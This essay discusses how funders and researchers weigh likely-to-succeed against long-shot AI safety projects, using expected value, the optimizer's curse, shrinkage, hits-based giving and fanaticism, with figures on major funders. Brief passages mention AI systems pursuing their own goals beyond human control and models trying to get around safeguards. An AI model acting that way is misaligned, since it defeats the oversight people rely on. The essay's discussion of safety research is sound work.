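# Safe bets and long shots in allocating AI safety effort

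## What makes a bet on AI safety safe

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The most extreme harms are catastrophes, such as a pandemic engineered with the help of an AI model, or AI systems that pursue their own goals and that people can no longer control. The money and careers available for preventing them are limited. Some projects will probably achieve something modest, while others will probably fail but would achieve a great deal if they succeeded.

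Suppose a foundation has $10 million to give. It can pay an established team to improve the tests that AI companies run on their models before release, which will almost certainly make the tests a little better. Or it can fund a new line of research that most experts expect to fail, but that would remove a large part of the danger from AI if it worked. A researcher planning the next five years faces much the same choice but has less room to hedge, because few people can do serious work on several research programmes at once, whereas a foundation can split its money. Most people would call the first option the safe bet, but whether that is a reason to choose it depends on what they mean by "safe".

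### Who makes the choice

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made most of these decisions in 2025. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave about $400 million to AI safety that year, according to the best guesses in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026. That is roughly 70% of the total for all the funders in the digest, with some double counting. For 2026, the digest puts Coefficient Giving at about $1 billion, but its share falls to a little over half because other funders are growing too. Its attitude to risk still has a large influence on which projects exist, though less than it did in 2025.

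The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, has far more wealth and a much shorter record. It had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, nearly all of it a stake in OpenAI, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, though the stake came with a restructuring that OpenAI completed only in October. By early December 2026, the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

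Only part of that money goes to AI safety. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's programme on AI risks, lists the programme's four areas: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The digest's estimate that the foundation will spend $250 million on AI safety in 2026 starts from the total for the whole programme, so spending on model safety may be a good deal lower.

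Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, valued at $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company's 5,300 employees may add much more, and Anthropic matches their gifts of equity, though many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. Pollard reports that charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for a share.

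Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its own shares into a separate fund if stockholders approve. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using that equity for lobbying or political giving, so the fund cannot support this kind of policy work, however likely it is to succeed. Because the new fortunes at both companies consist mostly of AI shares, the money available for safety will rise and fall with the industry.

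Individual researchers decide on a much smaller scale. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds with roots in the effective altruism movement, launched a Transformative AI Fund in 2026 for people and organisations that are starting something new. It began with about $1 million and expects most grants to be under $150,000. Its staff say that starting a project means months of uncertain fundraising, and that people who cannot get money in time may take a PhD place or a secure job that does less good. Some of the field's caution may therefore come from the need for income and delays in funding, rather than from a considered view of risk.

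### What they choose among

Technical work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems themselves safe. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the grantmaker Coefficient Giving cites its support for Redwood Research, which develops safeguards meant to keep working even when a model tries to get around them. It also cites its support for Percy Liang at Stanford University in building Cybench, a set of tests that measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.

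Policy work is research, advocacy and government work meant to change the rules for building and using AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* in this area covered law, international coordination and strategic analysis, among other topics, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. By that standard $10 million is a lot of money, enough for at least two of the largest typical grants at their full length or dozens of the smallest.

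The two kinds of work overlap. Coefficient Giving counts its support for two think tanks, RAND and the Center for New American Security, as policy research, yet some of that work concerns mechanisms that engineers would have to build into computer chips to enforce limits on their use. Views about the balance between the two have also changed. The early OpenAI team thought that a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Zaremba now calls that problem critical but only one part of what is needed.

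### Averages, spread and harm

To compare projects this different, funders often start from expected value, the average of an option's possible results weighted by their probabilities. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Since 10% of 5,000 is 500, the expected values are equal, and Coefficient Giving regards the grants as equally promising.

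They differ in variance, which measures how widely an option's possible results are spread around their average. If each result *x* has probability *p*, the expected value is the sum of *p* × *x* over all results, and the variance is the sum of *p* × (*x* − expected value)². The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and it is easier to read because it is in the same units as the results. It is zero for the certain grant and 1,500 deaths prevented for the gamble, which is three times the gamble's expected value.

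Unlike those two hypothetical grants, real grants sometimes backfire, leaving the world worse off than if nobody had funded the project. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a badly run advocacy campaign that sets back the policy it was meant to promote. An ordinary failure loses the funder's money and whatever else that money could have done, but a backfire also harms other people.

The natural way to measure a reduction in the risk of AI catastrophe is by the change in its probability. A single grant could change that probability only slightly, so a suitable unit is the basis point, which is one hundredth of a percentage point. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a cut of 1 basis point brings it to 9.99%, and a cut of 100 brings it to 9%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, even a cut of 1 basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation.

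### Four kinds of safe bet

People call a bet safe when they think its risk is low, but they use "risk" to mean at least four different things, and a project can be low in one kind of risk and high in another.

People often call a bet safe when they mean that it is likely to achieve something. For example, MATS pairs new researchers with expert mentors and, according to Coefficient Giving, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. A grant to a programme with that record is very likely to produce more safety researchers. But it could also do harm, because a fifth of the alumni end up elsewhere, and someone who has learned in detail how AI models work is well placed to take a job making them more powerful. The programme's high chance of success doesn't tell us whether this happens on a scale that matters, which remains an open question.

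"Safe" can also mean unlikely to do harm. If a historian spent two years studying how governments brought earlier dangerous technologies under control, the resulting book would be unlikely to raise the risk of an AI catastrophe, but officials might well never read it. Much of science is similar, and many of the science projects that Coefficient Giving funds finish their research without materially advancing their field. A funder who cared only about avoiding harm could fill a portfolio with such work and have no effect.

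A bet's odds can be well known and still bad, as in roulette, and the same can be true of grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds is closing as it opens the new one, made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, totalling just under $35 million. Anyone who traced the outcome of every grant would have a decent idea of how often a small early grant leads to something important. That might well be rare, and the new fund's staff expect most of their own grants to return little or nothing. By contrast, a first grant in an untried field may have an excellent chance of success, but there is no record from which to estimate it.

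Finally, a bet may be safe because it would be useful in many possible futures. Epoch AI, a research group that Coefficient Giving funds, publishes data on trends in AI. Governments will want such data whether progress is fast or slow, and whether private companies or states are in the lead. No one knows how the data would affect the probability of catastrophe in any of those futures, since they would have to influence an official, who would have to influence a decision that matters. By contrast, a project to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, from thieves might be almost sure to succeed in a future where a few companies keep their most dangerous models secret, but it would be nearly worthless in one where anyone can download models just as dangerous.

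People also use "safe" and "risky" more loosely. A "safe job" is safe for the person who holds it, regardless of what it does for the world. Donors sometimes call a grant risky because the recipient is a friend of the grantmaker, or because outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind it. They are reasonably worried about favouritism, but a grant to a stranger with fully public reasoning can still have a very small chance of achieving anything.

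### Three invented grants

To illustrate the conflict, suppose that the foundation with $10 million can make only one of three grants, because each would use the whole sum. The figures are invented and are not estimates of what $10 million buys. The grants are not labeled "technical" or "policy" because either kind of work could have any of the three profiles.

The steady grant has a 90% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1 basis point, and otherwise does nothing. The long shot has a 2% chance of cutting the risk by 100 basis points, and otherwise does nothing. The two-sided grant has a 10% chance of cutting the risk by 40 basis points and a 5% chance of raising it by 20, which leaves an 85% chance that it does nothing. Counting a cut in risk as positive, the expected values are:

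- Steady grant: 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 basis points
- Long shot: 0.02 × 100 = 2 basis points
- Two-sided grant: (0.10 × 40) − (0.05 × 20) = 4 − 1 = 3 basis points

| | Steady grant | Long shot | Two-sided grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value (basis points) | 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Standard deviation (basis points) | 0.3 | 14 | 13.1 |
| Chance of lowering the risk | 90% | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of no effect | 10% | 98% | 85% |
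| Chance of raising the risk | 0% | 0% | 5% |

A funder who wants the highest expected value chooses the two-sided grant. One who wants to be fairly sure of achieving something chooses the steady grant, giving up more than two thirds of the expected value. One who wants the highest expected value without any chance of making matters worse chooses the long shot. Each grant is the right choice under some rule that a sensible person might hold.

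The row of standard deviations shows a wider spread for the long shot than for the two-sided grant, although only the two-sided grant can do damage. Variance counts a result far above the average the same as one equally far below it, so a funder who uses it to measure danger will rate the long shot lower because of the size of its possible success. Anyone worried about harm has to assess it directly.

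These calculations take the probabilities as given, but in practice they are guesses. The long shot, with a payoff of 100, beats the steady grant's expected value of 0.9 only if its chance of success is above 0.9%. If the true chance is 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 50, its expected value drops to 0.5 and the steady grant wins. Few people could tell those two chances apart by reading a proposal. The two-sided grant is also sensitive to its chance of doing harm. If that chance is 10% instead of 5%, its expected value falls from 3 to 2, the same as the long shot's at 1 in 50. The errors may also be biased. Coefficient Giving suspects that its own models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic.

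Funders and researchers have answered this kind of problem in four main ways. Some prefer work that is likely to succeed. Others accept probable failure for a chance at a large success, a policy Coefficient Giving calls hits-based giving. A more cautious group wants above all to avoid doing harm or relying on unknown odds, and others would spread effort so that some of it is useful whatever happens. They disagree about whether the risk that matters is the funder's risk of achieving nothing or the world's risk of catastrophe, and about whether anyone can pick large successes in advance. Their answers affect how they would divide the $10 million between technical and policy work.

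## The case for work that is likely to succeed

The best case for preferring work that is likely to succeed starts with a funder who wants only the highest expected value but has good reason to distrust the estimates of it. The case doesn't rely on timidity or a wish to be sure of having made a difference, though either might lead someone to the same preference.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a foundation estimates the expected value of thirty proposals and funds the one with the highest estimate. Every estimate contains some error and is as likely to be too low as too high. The top proposal usually ranks first partly because it is very good and partly because the foundation overrated it, so on average it will turn out worse than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased.

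The effect can be large. If three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average. If the true values are 1 apart, the best option stands out more and the average overestimate falls to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The overestimate grows with the number of options. With thirty equally good options, the highest estimate is about 2 too high, according to Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

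The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on the same problem independently, explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse lies in expecting too much from the winner, not in choosing badly. If all thirty estimates are equally noisy and the foundation knows nothing else about the proposals, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice, but the foundation should expect less from it than estimated.

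Ranking proposals by their estimated value goes wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. Funders can judge a team that has improved safety tests before by what its last grant achieved. To estimate the value of an untried line of research, they have to guess whether the idea works, whether it will still work on much more capable models, and whether companies will adopt it. Larger errors can make a proposal look much better than it is, so speculative proposals will be overrepresented at the top of the list even if they are no better on average than the rest.

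### Shrinking the estimate

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a remedy in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He compares two restaurants, one averaging five stars from three reviews and the other 4.75 stars from 200. The second is the better bet, because three good reviews could easily be luck. He argues that donors should likewise start from a prior, their view of how much good projects of a given kind usually do, and move towards a new estimate only as far as its reliability warrants.

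Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found Anthropic, worked out the adjustment for the case where everything follows a normal distribution. Let the prior have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and let a project's estimate be *x*, with an error whose standard deviation is *e*. Then:

adjusted value = *m* + *w* × (*x* − *m*), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

The weight *w* is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one. Statisticians call this pull towards the prior "shrinkage".

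To see how it affects a ranking, suppose the foundation is comparing an ambitious project with a modest one. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that $10 million projects cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 basis point on average, with a standard deviation of 1 basis point.

| | Ambitious project | Modest project |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate (basis points) | 10 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 3 | 0.5 |
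| Weight on the estimate | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Adjusted value | 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 |

The modest project ranks higher, although its original estimate was less than a third of the ambitious project's. The ambitious project would have needed an estimate of 17 to rank equally.

Karnofsky considers a case where the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error is as large as the claim. A claim of *X* is then worth *X* / (*X*² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100. Donors who cut a wild estimate by 90% as a precaution may therefore still be far too generous. They also give applicants a reason to promise a lot and disclose very little.

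Karnofsky was arguing against decisions that rest on explicit expected-value formulas. But the adjusted figures, 1.9 and 2.6, are expected values too, and better ones than the raw 10 and 3. The philosopher Toby Ord made this objection in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He agreed that donors should adjust raw figures, but saw no reason to stop choosing the option with the highest expected value. Amodei replied that explicit calculations are often too hard to do well, and that rules of thumb can come closer to the right answer. That seems right in practice, but it makes "prefer good evidence" a shortcut for the calculation, and gives no reason to keep the rule when someone can do the calculation properly.

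The adjustment also rewards good evidence, which is not the same as a high chance of success. If a funder somehow knew that a grant had exactly a 2% chance of cutting the risk by 100 basis points, the estimate would contain no error and its expected value would stay at 2. Long shots lose out because their odds are usually guesses, not because the odds are long. (Nor does this require any dislike of unknown odds as such, since the aim is only to get the average right.)

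*The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that informal comparisons, such as going by gut feeling, are open to the optimizer's curse because they too involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

Much depends on the prior, and nobody has a good one for AI safety. Karnofsky admitted that he could not say whether to compare a charity with others of its kind, with all health charities or with charities in general. If long shots vary more than other projects do, with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the weight on the ambitious estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The ambitious project's adjusted value then rises from 1.9 to 5.5, well above the safer project's.

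Another commenter, David Barry, showed how large the effect can be in global health. He took an estimate of about $100 per life saved and assumed it was for a charity at the edge of the top 5%. The typical charity then saves a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities span a tenfold range, and for $4,500 if they span a ten-thousandfold range.

### If a few projects do most of the good

The normal distribution may also be the wrong shape. Outcomes in many fields are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few successes are far larger than all the others.

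Suppose that 99 projects in 100 follow the same distribution as before, but the remaining one is a hit, with a true value of around 10. The foundation would have to overrate an ordinary project enormously to give it an estimate of 10, but a hit would easily get one. A project with that estimate therefore has a 37% chance of being a hit, and the adjusted value of the ambitious project rises from 1.9 to 4.9, while the modest project stays at 2.6. The ambitious project has the higher adjusted value as long as more than about 1 project in 600 is a hit. Experience can hardly settle whether hits are that common, because at that rate the Long-Term Future Fund would expect only one or two among its 820 or so grants.

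Technology companies have better data from A/B tests, in which some users see a new feature and others don't. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) finds that a few outliers account for a large share of the gains at Microsoft's search engine Bing. It also finds that with tails this heavy, a company should shrink small positive estimates sharply, because those results are probably luck, and leave the outliers almost unchanged. A company that wrongly assumed a normal prior could be badly misled.

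But a typical Bing test assigns 20 million users at random, so its errors follow a predictable pattern, unlike errors about AI safety. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years at anything from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. An error about the overall danger may affect all AI safety grants equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Still, people who disagree by a factor of ten billion about the size of a risk are unlikely to estimate accurately how much of it one project can remove.

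Heavy-tailed errors shift the answer back towards modest work. If hits stay at 1 in 100 but one in five estimates of ambitious projects is a blunder, with an error standard deviation of 10 instead of 3, the ambitious project's adjusted value falls from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly below the modest project's. This reversal requires more than 17 blunders for every hit, which is a lot but not absurd for a young field. The statistical argument is therefore good evidence that the ambitious project is worth much less than 10, but much weaker evidence that it is worth less than the modest one.

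### Early results and learning

People who fund or do work that usually succeeds find out sooner whether their judgement is good. Suppose a funder believes its steady grants succeed 90% of the time, when the true rate is 70%. After fifty grants it will have about 35 successes instead of the 45 it expected, and it will know that something is wrong. Now suppose it believes its long shots succeed 2% of the time, when the true rate is 1%. Their expected value is half what the funder thinks, but fifty grants will barely reveal the error. The chance of no successes is 61% if the true rate is 1%, and 36% if it is 2%.

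Coefficient Giving tries to learn from its grants. Its staff forecast each grant's odds of success and track the forecasts over time, and it doesn't fund projects if it isn't sure what success would look like. Researchers benefit from quick results too. Someone who builds a safeguard and sees it fail within a month can fix it, and will probably build a better one next time.

Visible progress only helps if it is on the right problem. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists work that researchers can do now and that developers might use to make future systems safe. But Anthropic expects AI to have "radically transformed" any world in which that research matters. In 2025 it described its alignment measurements as "relatively surface-level", good enough for the chatbots of the time but not for later systems in high-stakes settings.

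One of Anthropic's examples is a detector that uses a model's internal activity to spot when the model is writing insecure code. If researchers have no real examples of the bad outputs they want to catch, they have to train the detector on artificial ones, and it may then miss real ones. A team could keep raising its score on the artificial examples without getting closer to a working safeguard.

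Early success can also mislead funders of policy work. After COVID-19, Coefficient Giving supported advocacy for stronger pandemic preparedness. The campaign had early momentum, but most of the proposed funding never came through.

The argument from feedback can even favour long shots, if a small trial is enough to reveal a large success. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 1,500 Bing experiments and concluded that the company should test more ideas with fewer users each. When a few huge successes account for most of the value, small tests are enough to find them, and larger tests mainly pick up effects that matter less. Some AI safety ideas may be like this. A few months of work might show whether a new way of monitoring models has promise, whereas nobody can run a small pilot of an international treaty. So the argument from feedback favours projects that people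 can test early, and some of those will probably fail.

### What failure costs

A failed project can do harm beyond the lost grant money. Its staff may leave the field, officials may stop listening to the people behind it, and donors may take their money elsewhere. Even Coefficient Giving, which aims for high expected value, concedes that the harm from failed bets, combined with its own tendency to optimism, can be "a practical reason to favor lower-risk opportunities" over riskier ones that look better in theory.

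The concession makes sense only if optimism inflates estimates of long shots more than estimates of other grants, because a funder who overrates every grant by 50% still ranks them correctly. Such uneven inflation is likely, since there is less evidence about long shots to correct the optimism.

The costs of failure can go straight into the estimate. Recall the steady grant and the long shot, which fail 10% and 98% of the time and have expected values of 0.9 and 2 basis points. If every failure costs *c* basis points through lost staff, reputation and funding, the expected values become:

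- Steady grant: 0.9 − 0.10*c*
- Long shot: 2 − 0.98*c*

The steady grant comes out ahead only if *c* is above 1.25, which is more than the steady grant achieves when it succeeds. Steady grants yield 0.9 basis points per $10 million, so each failure would have to destroy as much value as $14 million of them create. That is implausible for a funder that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year and warns everyone that some of its bets will fail. It is more plausible for a small policy group that depends on the trust of a few officials, or for a young researcher who will have to leave the field after one failed project.

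Some failures also produce something useful. Coefficient Giving's grants for gene drives, a genetic technology for fighting malaria, have not yet saved any lives, but they have advanced the science. For a project like that, *c* could be close to zero or even negative.

### How much of the preference survives

Small corrections can add up. Suppose that the long shot's true chance of success is 1.5% instead of 2%, and that each failure subtracts 0.7 basis points. Either change alone would leave the long shot well ahead, but together they lower its expected value to 0.81 basis points, just below the steady grant's 0.83. A funder who corrects for both will back modest projects more often than one who takes proposals at face value.

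But once the estimate includes these drawbacks, they give no further reason to prefer work that is likely to succeed. A funder who marks the long shot down again for being risky counts the same drawbacks twice. If the long shot is still ahead after they are counted once, anyone who wants the highest expected value should choose it.

Most funders usually cannot do the full calculation, so a sensible rule of thumb is to demand stronger evidence for larger claims and to choose the better-evidenced project when two estimates are close. They should not reject a project merely because it will probably fail. The rule also does not show which kind of work is the safer bet, and the belief that alignment research is more likely to succeed than policy work needs its own evidence.

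Funders can also reduce the noise in their estimates before they decide. If nine independent assessors gave the ambitious project an average estimate of 10, the standard deviation of the error would fall from 3 to 1, and the project's adjusted value would rise from 1.9 to 5.5 under the same prior. In practice, assessors read the same papers and talk to the same people, so their errors overlap and the gain would be smaller. The extra opinions would also more often lower the average than leave it at 10. Either way, a few more assessments cost very little compared with a $10 million grant.

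## The case for accepting a high chance of failure

Some long shots will still look best after a funder has corrected the estimates for noise, optimism and the downsides of failure. A funder who picks them has to accept failing most of the time. Holden Karnofsky defended doing so in *Hits-based giving*, a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He was willing to support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if its expected value was high enough, and he suspected that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail. He was also wary of expected value estimates, and had warned donors five years earlier not to take them literally.

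He starts from indifference to risk itself. Coefficient Giving gives the example of choosing between saving 500 lives for certain and a 10% chance of saving 5,000. If that chance rose to 11%, the gamble would be the better grant, even though it would still fail 89 times in 100. But indifference to risk doesn't favour long shots over safe bets. The case for seeking out long shots also depends on the claim that they are often better value than the safe bets still available.

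The current version of the policy, published in November 2025, is milder than the original. Coefficient Giving now expects some grants to achieve nothing, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good.

### Why long shots might be better value

The main argument is that somebody has probably already funded the safe opportunities, those with strong evidence, expert agreement and obvious appeal. Karnofsky added that good evidence is expensive to produce, so where it exists, others have usually spent years exploring the idea, and a new funder's money will change less.

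How far this holds in AI safety depends on what other funders are doing. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the field's money, so its own past choices largely determine which work is neglected. If it and the funders who follow its lead prefer ambitious projects, the neglected work could be dull and reliable, such as maintaining a widely used set of tests that nobody wants to pay for.

Foundations also have more freedom than governments, which have to justify their spending to voters, and firms, which have to satisfy shareholders. A foundation answers to few people, so it can back an idea that will take decades to produce results or that only specialists can recognise as important. The Rockefeller Foundation's successful crop research is a common example. If some long shots are good value, foundations may be the only institutions able to fund them, but this freedom doesn't itself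 make a long shot good value.

That advantage is larger for some AI safety work than for other work. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their current products reliable, but much less reason to fund research that would matter only for systems several generations away, or research that might show their own plans to be unsafe.

Coefficient Giving also doesn't require its staff to agree on a grant. Karnofsky thought that a compromise among many people would probably be defensible but was unlikely to have an extraordinary upside. To see why, suppose that 1,000 proposals include 10 hits, and that each reviewer would independently approve half of the hits and a tenth of the rest. On average, a single reviewer approves 5 hits and 99 other projects. If four reviewers all have to agree, they approve an average of about 0.6 hits and 0.1 other projects. A far larger share of the projects they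 approve are hits, but they find only an eighth as many hits and leave most of the money unspent.

The rule suits a funder that has plenty of money and can tolerate failed grants. Such a funder can still ask several assessors for estimates and average them without giving each assessor a veto. Karnofsky expected staff to seek a lot of advice and then decide for themselves. Senior leaders at Coefficient Giving still formally approve grants, but they often defer to whoever knows the subject best. One grant went from proposal to approval in three days.

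### Telling good long shots from bad ones

A funder who doesn't require strong evidence, expert agreement or a high chance of success needs other grounds for turning people down. Karnofsky conceded that a hits-based funder will often look overconfident and underinformed, and sometimes will actually be so.

Coefficient Giving's main safeguard is to ask for clear goals and outputs that it can check, even when nobody can test the underlying idea in advance. It also looks for people with excellent records, on the theory that past performance predicts future results even when the approach is new. This second test is hard to apply in a young field. *Project Tailwind*, its 2026 call for founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives, targets problems "that no one owns". Few people can have a record of solving such problems, so a founder's record will usually come from some other kind of work.

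Another safeguard is to compare the best and worst plausible cases. Staff ask how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals, and how much damage it could do if it were badly misguided. They look for projects whose worst case is acceptable and where even partial success would be valuable. Karnofsky offered this as an approximation to expected value, but it can be a rough one. The three invented grants have best cases of 1, 100 and 40 basis points and worst cases of 0, 0 and −20. The long shot looks clearly best on those figures alone, although the two-sided grant has the higher expected value. The comparison leaves out how likely each case is, which is the hardest thing to estimate about a long shot.

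Karnofsky also distinguished tolerance for failure from arrogance. He thought funders who back a contrarian idea should say how unsure they are, study the case against it and keep to ordinary ethics. In his view, people convinced enough of their ideas to deceive or coerce others had done a great deal of harm. Funders can't rely on an expected value calculation to keep them within ordinary ethics, since a large enough imagined benefit could seem to justify almost any lie.

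### How many bets it takes

If *n* independent projects each have probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of bets | Chance of at least one success, at 2% each | At 4% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 10% | 18% |
| 20 | 33% | 56% |
| 50 | 64% | 87% |
| 100 | 87% | 98% |

A funder that makes fifty bets, each with a 2% chance of success, has a 64% chance of at least one success. If it makes only five bets at 4% each, that chance is 18%. To reach a 90% chance of at least one success, it would need 114 bets at 2% each. At $10 million per bet, these would cost $1.14 billion, slightly more than Coefficient Giving's estimated AI safety spending for all of 2026.

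Whether long shots do better than steady grants also depends on how many grants a funder makes. A single long shot does better than a single steady grant only 2% of the time. But one successful long shot cuts the risk by 100 basis points, while fifty steady grants cut it by at most 50, so fifty long shots will do better than fifty steady grants 64% of the time. With thirty-five or more grants of each kind, the long shots are more likely than not to do better.

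None of this raises the expected value of a long shot, which stays at 2 basis points per grant however many a funder makes. Making many bets helps funders who want to be fairly sure of achieving something, or who would give up after a run of failures, but only if the bets are independent. GiveWell recommends grants for deworming children even though it believes the treatment most likely has little or no effect on their later livelihoods, because there is a small chance of a large effect and the pills are cheap. Fifty deworming programmes would mostly succeed or fail together, since they all depend on whether the treatment has that effect.

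A researcher who spends five years on each project can fit about seven into a career. If each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 13%. Someone who badly wants a success of their own may therefore have a good reason to choose safer work. But a field with fifty researchers, each pursuing one long shot, is in the same position as a foundation with fifty such grants.

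### How much to put at risk

In *Donors are holding AI wealth at enormous risk*, Lewars (2026) argues that most large donors are too cautious with their giving and not cautious enough with their wealth. Many of his readers hold most of their wealth in the shares of a single AI company but give almost entirely to charities with the strongest evidence. He suggests they diversify their wealth and take more risk with their giving. Lewars advises wealthy donors and runs a global health fund of the kind he recommends, a conflict of interest that he discloses.

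As a starting point, he proposes putting about 70% of donations into well-evidenced charities, 20 to 30% into funds that tolerate failure, and up to 10% directly into the most speculative projects. He takes his benchmark for failure from venture capital, where about two thirds of investments lose money and only about 4% return more than ten times the amount invested. Donors often tell him they have a very high tolerance for risk, then say they made fewer than ten grants last year, all directly to projects. At a 4% hit rate, nine grants have a 69% chance of producing no hits, so he steers these donors towards funds that make dozens of grants a year.

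Lewars admits that venture investors have an advantage over donors. They can see from prices when a company is failing, and they stop funding it. A donor gets no such signal without careful monitoring, and may keep funding a failed project to avoid an awkward conversation. He advises donors to define failure before they start and to distinguish it from a mistake. If they expect 65% of grants to fail and 65% do, nothing has gone wrong, but they have something to learn if those grants did harm or went to frauds.

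Lewars also thinks the new AI fortunes strengthen the case for risk, because the money is reaching safer causes first. GiveWell has lowered the bar for its grants from eight times its benchmark to six, so the least cost-effective grants it will fund now do a quarter less good per dollar. A fall of that size would take the modest AI safety project from the previous section from 2.6 basis points to 1.95, about level with the ambitious project's 1.9. But GiveWell's figures are for global health, and although Lewars also expects AI safety to be extremely well funded next year, he doesn't show that its safer projects will run out of room for more money before its riskier ones.

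One commenter asked Lewars why donors should keep a low-risk core instead of giving everything to the opportunity with the highest expected value, or to a few that might qualify. Lewars called these options defensible, but said he hadn't wanted to recommend something so extreme without knowing the donor. He also said he would favour a spread of promising ideas over a single one.

The commenter has the stronger argument if expected value is the only goal. Suppose a donor gives $10 million a year, with 70% going to steady grants that yield 0.9 basis points per $10 million and 30% to long shots that yield 2. The split yields 1.23 basis points a year, which is 38% less than putting everything into long shots. A very large donor has to spread the money anyway, because the best project can absorb only so much, but someone with $100,000 rarely reaches that limit.

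Lewars's experience suggests a better defence of the safe core than the one he gave. He thinks that most donors who took venture-style risks with their grants would quit after a year, since a failed grant is embarrassing and hard to explain to a spouse or a friend. A donor who puts everything into long shots and quits after a year achieves 2 basis points in expectation, while one who keeps to the cautious split for two years achieves 2.46. The safe core may therefore be worth its lower expected impact per year if it keeps a nervous donor giving, but this doesn't justify it for a donor who wouldn't quit.

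### When the odds become tiny

The long shots discussed so far have a few per cent chance of success, but the same reasoning seems to apply to far worse odds, and this is the main philosophical objection to it. If only expected value counts, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than a trillion lives is better than saving one life for certain. Philosophers call the general view fanaticism. It holds that for any sure good, however great, and any probability, however small, some prize is large enough that you should take the gamble.

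The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson describes a choice he calls Dyson's Wager in *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*. You can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to speculative research on running minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of making possible an enormous number of blissful lives. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, provided that the number of lives is large enough and that the value of good lives always grows in proportion to their number. Most people find this absurd, and Wilkinson shares the intuition.

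The case for accepting a high chance of failure is harder to reject than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems like an improvement. But after 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

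There are only three possible responses. You can be reckless, and accept that the last ticket is better than the first. You can be timid, and say that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a tiny drop in the odds. Or you can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with both recklessness and timidity. A reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however slight, above every finite good. A timid theory can make the best choice depend on events in remote parts of space and time that nobody can affect.

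Wilkinson chooses recklessness. In his version of the chain, each step lowers the odds by one part in a million, so getting below one in a trillion takes about 28 million steps, and it is even harder to say which step was the mistake. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) adds that people who avoid fanaticism must let their choices depend on such things as events in ancient India. If extra good counts for less once the world already contains a lot of it, a donor would need to know how well people lived thousands of years ago before deciding between malaria nets and research. Avoiding fanaticism can also mean choosing the safe option today while knowing that you would prefer the gamble if you learned more.

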